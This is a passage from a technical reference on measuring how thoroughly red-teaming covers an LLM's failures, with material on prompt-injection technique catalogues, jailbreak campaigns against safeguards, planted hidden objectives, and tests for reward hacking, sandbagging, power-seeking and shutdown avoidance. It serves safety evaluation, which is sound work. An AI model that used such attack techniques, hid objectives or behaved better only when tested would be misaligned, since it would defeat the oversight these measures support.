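*OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, applies this measure to successful attacks and treats a higher value as a sign of broader coverage of the target's vulnerabilities. That doesn't follow, because very different prompts can exploit the same weakness.

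The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It starts from a table of the similarities between all the prompts, divided by the number of prompts, and uses the table's eigenvalues λ_i, which describe how the variation is spread across independent directions:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to the number of prompts, when no two have anything in common. In this invented example of 100 prompts, prompts of the same kind are identical and prompts of different kinds have a similarity of zero.

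| Set of 100 prompts | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All one kind | 0 | 1 |
| Two kinds, 50 each | 0.51 | 2 |
| Ten kinds, ten each | 0.91 | 10 |
| Twenty kinds, five each | 0.96 | 20 |
| Ten kinds, one with 91 prompts and the rest with one each | 0.17 | 1.6 |

Average distance barely changes between ten kinds and twenty, while the Vendi score doubles. This makes the Vendi score easier to interpret, but it tends to rise with the number of prompts, so comparisons need sets of equal size. The last set has as many kinds as the third but scores close to the minimum on both measures. The low score is reasonable for judging whether a training set is balanced, but it is a drawback for finding rare failures, because the nine prompts that are the only ones of their kind may be the most valuable in the set.

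Both scores also depend on the model that produces the embeddings, and attackers can learn to inflate them. AutoPI cites earlier work in which attackers raised their diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings. AutoPI replaces the goal in each attack with a placeholder before comparing attacks, so that the same trick doesn't look new when it is used for a different goal.

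### Six categories or 34 techniques

Two recent studies show how much the level of detail matters. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six categories of failure: reward hacking, deceptive alignment, leaking data, deliberately underperforming, misusing tools and manipulating the written reasoning. Their score is the share of categories in which at least one prompt draws a response above a threshold:

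coverage = (1/6) × Σ [highest score in category j > threshold τ_j]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Their system searches for failures while keeping coverage and diversity above set minimums. They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and gave every method the same number of queries.

| Method | Confirmed findings | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
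| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Known attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attacker | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Full system | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| Full system without the coverage minimum | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| Full system without the diversity minimum | 39 | 4 of 6 |

The sixth row is the best reason to measure coverage. Without the minimum, the system found almost as many failures, but in only two categories, which a count of findings alone would not show.

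The score is much less useful for comparing the better methods, because three of them have the maximum score. The templates had one finding in the category for manipulated reasoning and the full system had five, but both get the same credit. Wei and colleagues say that the baselines leave clear blind spots. At this level of detail, that is true of the human experts and the random prompts but not of the other two baselines.

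*AutoPI* measures coverage at three levels. Its catalogue groups the 34 techniques into six classes by how an injection tries to influence the model, such as by faking its source or giving a reason to comply. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful attack used it. The study compares two versions of AutoPI with three other attackers. One version works through the whole catalogue, and the other keeps revising a single strong opening attack. Of the other attackers, PIMiner uses its strategy library, Climbing the Hill learned to attack by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to revise its attacks.

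These results are against Qwen3.6-35B. Each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. For these rates, every attacker used roughly the same amount of computing except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much, so its 62.2% is an upper limit on what it would reach with an equal budget. The coverage figures for the three competing attackers come from longer runs.

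| Attacker | Success rate | Classes, of 6 | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, one opening attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the hardest tasks | 5 | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |

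Three attackers cover every class, as in Wei and colleagues' study, and differences appear only at the level of techniques. Climbing the Hill succeeded most often, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI are a real counterpart to the invented attackers, since the version with the higher success rate covered fewer techniques.

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show different techniques, so the last column compares attackers at equal sample size, using the average number of techniques in random sets of 98 successes. AutoPI still leads, but its advantage over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. Many of its techniques probably appear in only a few successes, so a smaller sample often leaves them out.

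On a second benchmark, where the comparison used only eight successes per attacker, the order reversed. PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner's attacks there combined about five techniques each and AutoPI's fewer than two, so a few of PIMiner's attacks covered more of the list. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo when the researchers cut the sample to eight successes, and AutoPI took the lead only from about 60. Counting every technique in a successful attack also credits techniques that may have contributed nothing.

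A more basic worry is that AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue that the study uses to score them, and the same two researchers created both AutoPI and the catalogue. The study has two safeguards. A language model labels every attack from its text alone, with no information about which attacker wrote it, and at least two of three labeling runs must agree. The researchers also calculate scores that don't use the catalogue.

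Those scores give AutoPI less of an advantage. With one embedding model, its average distance was 0.47 and PIMiner's was 0.45, and both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With another, PIMiner led on both measures, with a Vendi score of 13.9 against at most 11.8 for AutoPI. AutoPI led with both embedding models only in scenarios where the standard opening attack failed. In those, it led by 14.9 to 10.1 on the Vendi score with the first model. The labeling also lost about 10% of PIMiner's successes, mostly because a safety filter blocked the labeling model, and this may have lowered PIMiner's count a little. So AutoPI's attacks seem more varied than most of its competitors', but its lead over PIMiner is smaller and less certain than it looks from the 31 to 22 count.

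The headline result for Claude Haiku 5.5 needs more caution because each attacker had only four to six successes. The abstract reports that AutoPI's class-level coverage was between 25% and 400% higher than its competitors'. AutoPI reached five classes, and the others reached four, two and one. AutoDojo reached only one, so a single extra success in a new class could have cut the 400% to 150%.

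## Estimating the failures that no test has found

Coverage scores measure tests against a list, so they leave out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of or come across. Testers can still use how often each known kind has turned up to estimate how many kinds are missing. Few are probably missing if every known kind has turned up many times, but there are probably others to find if many have turned up only once.

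### Counting failures like species

Ecologists estimate how many insect species live in a forest from surveys that catch common species repeatedly but miss many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. It treats each input as a captured insect, whose species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the bug it triggers or the path it takes through the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the method isn't tied to a particular programming language, testing goal or tool. When testing a language model, we can treat each finding as an insect and each kind of failure as a species.

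Suppose a red team has 200 findings of 40 kinds. It has seen 12 kinds once, 6 kinds twice and the other 22 more often. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ f1 / n

Here f1 is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of findings, so the chance is 12/200, or 6%. If the findings are independent, each of the 200 was equally likely to arrive last. Whichever came last would have been new only if no other finding was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. The 201st should have about the same chance of being new.

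The 6% applies to findings, not tests, so if one test in 50 produces a finding, the team can expect a new kind of finding about once every 830 tests.

A second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the smallest plausible number of kinds in total:

total kinds ≥ S + f1² / (2 · f2)

S is the number of kinds of failure seen so far, and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. The estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52, so at least 12 kinds have probably not been found yet.

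The simplest case is when all the rare kinds are equally rare, each turning up λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen kinds is therefore the square of the number seen once, divided by double the number seen twice. In this example λ is 1, and the ratio is 12 : 12 : 6. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more of them will be unseen than the formula gives, so its result is a lower limit.

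The 12 kinds of failure not yet found make up 23% of the estimated 52 kinds, but only 6% of the failures this attacker would find next. They are rare for this attacker, but they could still be common among real users, or very harmful.

Three invented campaigns, each with 200 findings of 40 kinds, show how much the rare kinds matter:

| Kinds seen once | Kinds seen twice | Chance that the next finding is new | Estimated minimum number of kinds |
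|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1% | 40 |
| 12 | 6 | 6% | 52 |
| 30 | 5 | 15% | 130 |

A report that gave only the number of kinds found would make these campaigns look equally thorough.

The counts can also help a team decide whether to continue. A related formula in *STADS* gives an estimate of about eight new kinds in another 200 findings from the second campaign. This is lower than 12, which is 6% of 200, because the chance of finding a new kind falls as the team finds more of them. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond twice the size of the original sample.

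### How well the estimates worked on software

Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library for a week and counted the distinct paths its inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 that only one input had taken and 70 that exactly two had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 6,370 paths that AFL could reach, of which it had found 78%.

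Twelve hours later, AFL had found only about 150 more paths, and the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 paths and seemed almost finished. So the first estimate was probably much too high, although the formula is meant to give a lower limit, and the second was slightly too low.

Early in the same run, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 when AFL suddenly found many more. AFL saves any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so one lucky input can lead to a new region of the program. Böhme compares such regions to Madagascar. A survey of the world's rain forests that skipped the island would miss the many species that live only there.

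In a larger experiment, Böhme ran an extended version of AFL on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. For four of the programs, the estimated total was within 10% of the true total after 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours to reach that accuracy. The "true" total was based on the results at 100 hours, so it could be too low. For one program, the average number of paths found rose from 7,656 at 100 hours to 10,846 at 800 hours. The estimate at 100 hours was that only 66% of the paths had been found, which was a much better guide to how many remained than the slowing rate of discovery.

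### Applying the estimates to red teaming

Both formulas assume that the chance of hitting each kind of failure stays about the same throughout the search. Many automated attackers are designed to change those chances. An attacker that repeats whatever worked will soon have hit most of its kinds of failure many times, so f1 will be low and the search will look nearly complete. The Gopher attacker that kept generating questions about invisibility is an extreme case. The estimate would correctly predict that this attacker was unlikely to find anything new, but a different attacker might find new failures right away.

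An attacker rewarded for novelty causes the opposite error. It avoids repeating itself, so many kinds appear only once, and the formulas overestimate how many remain. Böhme says the framework doesn't apply to fuzzers designed to take a different path with every input. For these fuzzers, f1 equals n, and the estimated chance of finding something new is always 100%. An attacker that works through the cells of a taxonomy one by one causes a similar problem.

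AFL's search also adapts, but the resulting error shrank over time in Böhme's experiments because the search found fewer and fewer new paths to build on. A language-model attacker that keeps learning may not stabilize in the same way. One solution is to stop training the attacker, draw a fresh sample of attacks from it and apply the formulas only to that sample. The formulas still work if the attacker is more likely to produce some kinds of attack than others, as long as those probabilities stay fixed.

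Even then, the result covers only failures that this attacker can trigger and this judge can detect. For example, an attacker that writes only in English won't find failures that occur only in Swahili.

Judge errors distort these estimates more than they distort an ordinary success rate, because the formulas depend heavily on the rarest kinds of failure. Suppose the judge in the invented example wrongly flags four more responses, and each looks like a new kind of failure. The number of kinds seen once rises to 16, and the estimated minimum number of kinds rises from 52 to 65. Sorting findings into kinds is also difficult. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

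Teams that merge duplicates before training need to record how many times each kind of failure was found. If they keep only one example of each, every kind will look as though it turned up once.

### Estimating from two teams' overlap

Another method is to have two teams test the same target separately. If the second team finds most of the failures that the first team found, there are probably few that both missed. If their findings barely overlap, there are probably many.

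In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of Anvil, an automated system in which Claude models search for ways past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic compared Anvil with people who had attacked the same biological-weapons safeguards for rewards. Researchers sampled both sets of attack records, and Claude sorted the strategies into 54 groups. Of these, 30 appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human records, and 6 only in Anvil's.

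People therefore used 48 groups, and Anvil used 30 of those, or 62.5%. If Anvil was equally likely to use the strategies that people missed, its 36 groups are also 62.5% of the total. The estimate is:

total ≈ 48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58 groups

The estimate of 58 is only about four more than the 54 already seen. It is this reference's own calculation, not Anthropic's.

The estimate is probably too low, because people and Anvil are likely to have missed some of the same strategies. If there were 100 groups and 42 were too hard for either side to find, the overlap would contain no information about those 42, and the estimate would still be about 58. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from. If some of those came from earlier human attacks, part of the overlap is copying, which lowers the estimate further. If two teams deliberately divided the work, their small overlap would make the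 estimate too high.

The result also depends heavily on how Claude grouped the attacks. Suppose ten of the shared groups each combined two versions of a strategy, one used by people and the other by Anvil. Splitting each of those groups in two would leave 20 shared groups, 28 used only by people and 16 used only by Anvil. The estimated total would become 48 × 36 / 20, or about 86 groups, of which 64 have been seen. The estimated number of missing groups would rise from four to 22, even though the attacks were the same.

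Sampling may have had a similar effect. A strategy missing from the sample of Anvil's records could still appear in the full set, and then the true overlap would be larger and the estimate should be lower. The estimate also counts groups of strategies, which differed a good deal in how well they worked. The median score was 0.65 for the groups that only Anvil used and 0.38 for those that only people used. Anvil also had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups. So 58 is a rough estimate of how many groups of strategies testers like these would use, and the number of weaknesses in the safeguards could be quite different.

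### What earlier testers had missed

Anvil's other results show how much a search can miss. In one of the earlier contests, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three more. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company's automated system, which the roadmap doesn't name, tried the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. Within 24 to 48 hours, it beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The lack of severe jailbreaks on most questions in the contest had been weak evidence that the safeguards were sound.

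An older automated attacker also missed failures that a newer one found. On a set of 124 cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's previous best system got past the safeguards on 75, while Anvil did so on 118 with a similar budget. The safeguards therefore failed against Anvil on at least 43 tasks where they had held against the older system. 智东西 also reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable Claude model. An estimate of undiscovered failures can therefore go out of date even if the target never changes.

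In another cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anvil succeeded on all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. Anthropic found that nine of the experts' successes had relied on help from other models with weaker safeguards or none, which its rules didn't allow. Without a check like this, those nine would have been counted in an overlap estimate as evidence about the protected models.

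Anthropic also used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop its models from revealing their private reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts, although the worst leaks that each found were about equally serious. The study then measured newer versions of the classifiers in three ways:

| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
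| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its runs succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The adaptive attacks still worked, though they took at least three times as many requests, so the problem is further from solved than the replayed attacks suggest. The live figures are the closest to what developers care about, but Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements to its defenses over the same period and can't attribute the whole drop in live traffic to Anvil. It says only that better results against Anvil went along with fewer successful attacks in real use.

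### When tests find nothing

A 0% failure rate is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. If each test independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, so a team that sees no failures can give 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to safety tests. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so even a perfect score can only put an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. The next table shows how many failures could still occur in a million similar requests after such a score.

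| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Possible failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect score is still useful evidence against fairly common failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure, but one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. Kaur found that seven of eight widely used test sets are large enough to make a perfect score unlikely at a 1% failure rate, but none is large enough at 0.1%. Kaur argues that for very rare and very harmful failures, adding more prompts soon becomes impractical and developers need other kinds of evidence.

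Many test sets also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests, because their prompts are variations on a limited number of templates. A standard correction divides the number of tests by:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a template, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 520 prompts would then count as about 274, and the upper limit would roughly double to 1.1%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the clusters directly.

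Sampling several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. In a test of Claude 2, Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. Those figures give a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. The share of bad responses among all 1,640 would be closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

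The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from ordinary use. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts but only about 0.06 between the test prompts and the real queries. A perfect score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. However, the tests may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries.

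### Why adaptive attempts don't count separately

The rule of three does not hold when an attacker learns from each refusal. Suppose an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, and none of them produces a failure. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the whole sequence depends on the expert's first idea and the model's early replies. If the first idea was bad, all 100 messages may have been variations on it.

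To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. If five separate campaigns all failed, the upper limit on the chance that another would succeed would be 45%. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, so this limit comes from solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05.) Counting all 500 messages as independent tests would give a limit of 0.6%, which is a poor guide to what a new attacker could achieve.

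A good attacker's failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is safe. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Failure is therefore nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Five failures in a row by this second attacker would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first.

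Success rate against unsafe models is not enough to judge an attacker, because two attackers with the same rate can differ in how often they succeed against acceptable models. Developers can measure this difference by testing each attacker on a model that they know has the failure and on one that they believe is acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories often build models with known failures, but that almost none report how often their attackers succeed against them. A failed campaign would be even less meaningful if the target could tell when it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

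### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. A prompt that causes a failure once in 100 tries is much more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, but both will usually pass a single test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it will show the behavior in question. They then look at how this probability rises among the worst queries and extend the trend to a larger number of queries. In this invented example, the team has tested 1,000 queries:

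| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (10^−4) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% (10^−2) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% (10^−1) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% (10^−0.5) | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues assume that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. For example, −log p might halve with each tenfold increase. Statistical theory predicts a pattern like this for the extremes of many distributions. They fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

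The experiments tested forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with a language model writing 100,000 queries for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries and was checked against as many as 90,000 others, up to about three orders of magnitude more. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single fixed harmful answer, because it can be calculated without generating thousands of responses.

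The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

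| Quantity forecast | Trend in the worst queries | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

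The last row in the table covers the risk that small chances of failure add up across different queries, just as they do across repeated attempts at one goal. A failure can therefore become likely even if no single query looks dangerous in testing.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked each response for a key piece of harmful information, however it was worded. They forecast whether any query would draw out that information more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. This takes far more computing power, although testers could save some by sampling fewer responses to queries that are clearly not among the worst.

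The method also works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of ordinary instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any set led the model to seek power or avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model would do in a real task.

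They also used the forecasts to choose between an attacker that could send many queries and one that could send fewer but better ones. The forecasts were right about which attacker would do better 63% of the time, only somewhat better than the 54% from always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

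All these forecasts assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and a person who does can reach queries that the test set would almost never contain. The researchers also did not check the forecasts at the scale of a real product with billions of queries, where the trend would have to hold over a much longer range. They suggest continuing to measure the worst queries after release, so that each forecast covers a shorter range and developers can update it as users' behavior changes.

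## How to test whether a coverage metric deserves trust

A coverage score deserves trust if test sets with higher scores find more failures or make better training data. Software engineers have long debated the same question about code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. More coverage should help, because a test can't find a bug in code it never runs. But a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, and larger suites tend to run more code, so when they find more bugs, the reason may be their size rather than their coverage.

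### Code coverage and the size of the test suite

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, along with their developers' tests. They drew 31,000 random suites from those tests, 1,000 at each size, with sizes ranging from 3 to 3,000 tests. They used a tool to make thousands of mutants of each program, which are copies with one small change, such as a reversed condition. They measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants it detected.

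The study compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of test suites in which the suite with more coverage also caught more mutants, minus the share in which it caught fewer. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Much of coverage's apparent value came from the number of tests in a suite. Tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were compared together, but it was always lower among suites of equal size. For the program Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, and for Joda Time it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero.

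Inozemtseva and Holmes also counted only the mutants in code that a suite had run, which measures how thoroughly the suite tested that code. With this measure, tau for the database program HSQLDB was −0.35, so suites that ran more code tended to catch a smaller share of the faults in it. A red team that tries one weak attack in every cell of a taxonomy could likewise get a high coverage score without testing the cells thoroughly.

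Stricter definitions of coverage didn't help. The study used three definitions, one of them close to a standard for aircraft software, and they ranked the test suites almost identically. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reached a different result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, presented at the same conference. They compared whole suites across about 250 Java projects, because a developer normally has one suite to judge, not thousands of random ones. The share of statements a suite ran was a good predictor of the share of mutants it caught, and adding suite size didn't improve the prediction.

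Six years later, Holmes and Gopinath, with six others, addressed the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that correlations among random suites of equal size provide little information about real testing, because developers don't pick tests at random until they have a fixed number. It also points out that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If 90% of suites catch a particular bug, even a perfect metric can have a correlation of only about 0.58 with catching it. This second criticism applies mainly to studies of single bugs. It weakens Inozemtseva and Holmes's result less, because they scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

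Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran an experiment with 231 real bugs. They built suites by adding a test only if it ran code that the earlier tests had missed, and compared them with random suites of the same size. On average, the suites built for coverage were more likely to catch the bug. But when the researchers removed tests from a suite that caught the bug while keeping its coverage the same, the smaller suite was much less likely to catch it.

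These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Using coverage to choose what to test next works better than choosing at random, but full coverage is weak evidence that testing is finished.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers adapted code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold, and it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In a small worked example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same network has 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

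The study used eight image networks, six that classify pictures and two that steer a car. Two standard attacks altered test images to make the networks err, and a term added to each attack pushed it to activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each. The study compared neuron coverage with the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between these measures. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

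Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that neuron coverage may still have uses, and they mainly warn against making it the goal of test generation.

Earlier studies had reported that tests with high neuron coverage found more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this was probably because the tests came from a search for adversarial examples. Similarly, if a strong red-team attacker has both high coverage and many findings, its skill may explain both.

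*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a measure called input domain coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. The measure ignores neurons. It reduces each input to a few learned features and counts the combinations of features that the tests include. This is closer to a taxonomy of harms and techniques than to neuron coverage, so the result is mildly encouraging for red teaming, although the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

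### Some checks that need only arithmetic

Before running any experiment, a team can check how a coverage score behaves as the test set grows. Kim and colleagues argue that the score should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum.

They show that a recent neural metric, NLC, fails on all three. NLC measures how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no tests were removed. NLC's inventors had suggested keeping only tests that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by as much as 10.42%.

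Several scores that red teams use can fall when a test is added. Two prompts with nothing in common have an average distance of 1 and a Vendi score of 2. Adding a copy of one of them lowers the average distance to 0.67 and the Vendi score to 1.89. These scores are reasonable measures of variety, but a team that used them to measure coverage would wrongly conclude that the extra test had reduced it.

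The share of taxonomy cells tried passes all three checks, as long as the taxonomy stays fixed. The share of the alphabet's letters that appear in the prompts also passes, though it would be useless as a measure of safety testing. Testing whether a score is related to failures is harder and requires experiments.

### Planted flaws

In ordinary testing, nobody knows how many failures a model has. Researchers can instead train known flaws into a copy of the model and count how many each test set exposes. If the coverage metric is trustworthy, sets with higher scores should expose more of these flaws, even among sets of the same size.

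Here is an invented example, in which four sets of 500 prompts each search for 40 planted flaws.

| Test set | Word diversity | Techniques tried | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 30% | 9 |
| B | 0.55 | 55% | 17 |
| C | 0.70 | 45% | 14 |
| D | 0.85 | 35% | 10 |

The number of techniques tried ranks the sets in the same order as the number of flaws found, so tau is 1. Word diversity gets three of the six pairs right and three wrong, so tau is 0. A real comparison would need many more sets, from several attackers, because the rankings of four sets can agree by chance. It should also include sets of different quality from the same attacker, or the attacker's skill could again explain the result.

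In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting the errors of the reward models used in RLHF. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated what was wrong with the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which like many red teams could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The experiment tested auditors and their tools. Testing a coverage metric takes many planted flaws of different kinds, because a model with one hidden objective can't show whether the coverage score rises with the number of flaws found.

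The planted flaws also have to resemble natural ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite research which found that software bugs planted by hand were harder to detect than real bugs, while automatically generated mutants were a fairly good substitute. A flaw trained into a language model could be easier to find than a natural one because it is unusually consistent, or harder to find because its designers trained the model to conceal it.

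Chen, Gopinath and colleagues measure how closely a planted flaw resembles a real one by their probabilistic coupling, the chance that a test that catches the planted flaw also catches the real one. If two tests catch a planted flaw and one of them also catches the real flaw, the coupling is 0.5. For each real flaw, they take its highest coupling with any planted flaw. A red team could use failures that users reported in earlier versions of a model as the real flaws. If the tests that expose the planted flaws rarely expose any of these failures, success on planted flaws is poor evidence about real ones.

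### Failures found later

A more direct test is whether the score predicts what other people find later. The team records the score before release. An independent team that hasn't seen the taxonomy or the results then attacks the model. Reports from real use can serve the same purpose, but they take longer to arrive.

Comparing different models this way is difficult because a popular model attracts more attackers, so it may have more reported failures even if its developers tested it better. Comparing cells within one model avoids this problem. Suppose a taxonomy has 40 cells and the red team leaves out ten, chosen at random. Developers repair the failures found in the other 30. If the independent team then finds failures in three of the 30 tested cells (10%) and five of the ten untested ones (50%), coverage helps predict where failures remain. If the shares are about equal, testing a cell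 made little difference. The random choice matters because teams tend to leave out the cells that are hardest to test, and those may have more failures anyway.

Many later failures may fit no cell at all. The team should count those separately, because they show how much the taxonomy left out.

This test can also show that a covered cell was barely tested. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

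Even good results in practice are hard to interpret, because a developer may improve several defenses at once, as Anthropic did while using Anvil.

### Reworded prompts

Rewording a set of tests should leave its coverage score about the same. To check this, a team can have a model paraphrase every prompt, keep the paraphrases that use the same technique for the same goal and get the same result, and calculate the score again. The team should also replace some of the original prompts with attacks that use a new technique in similar wording. This should change the score much more than paraphrasing does.

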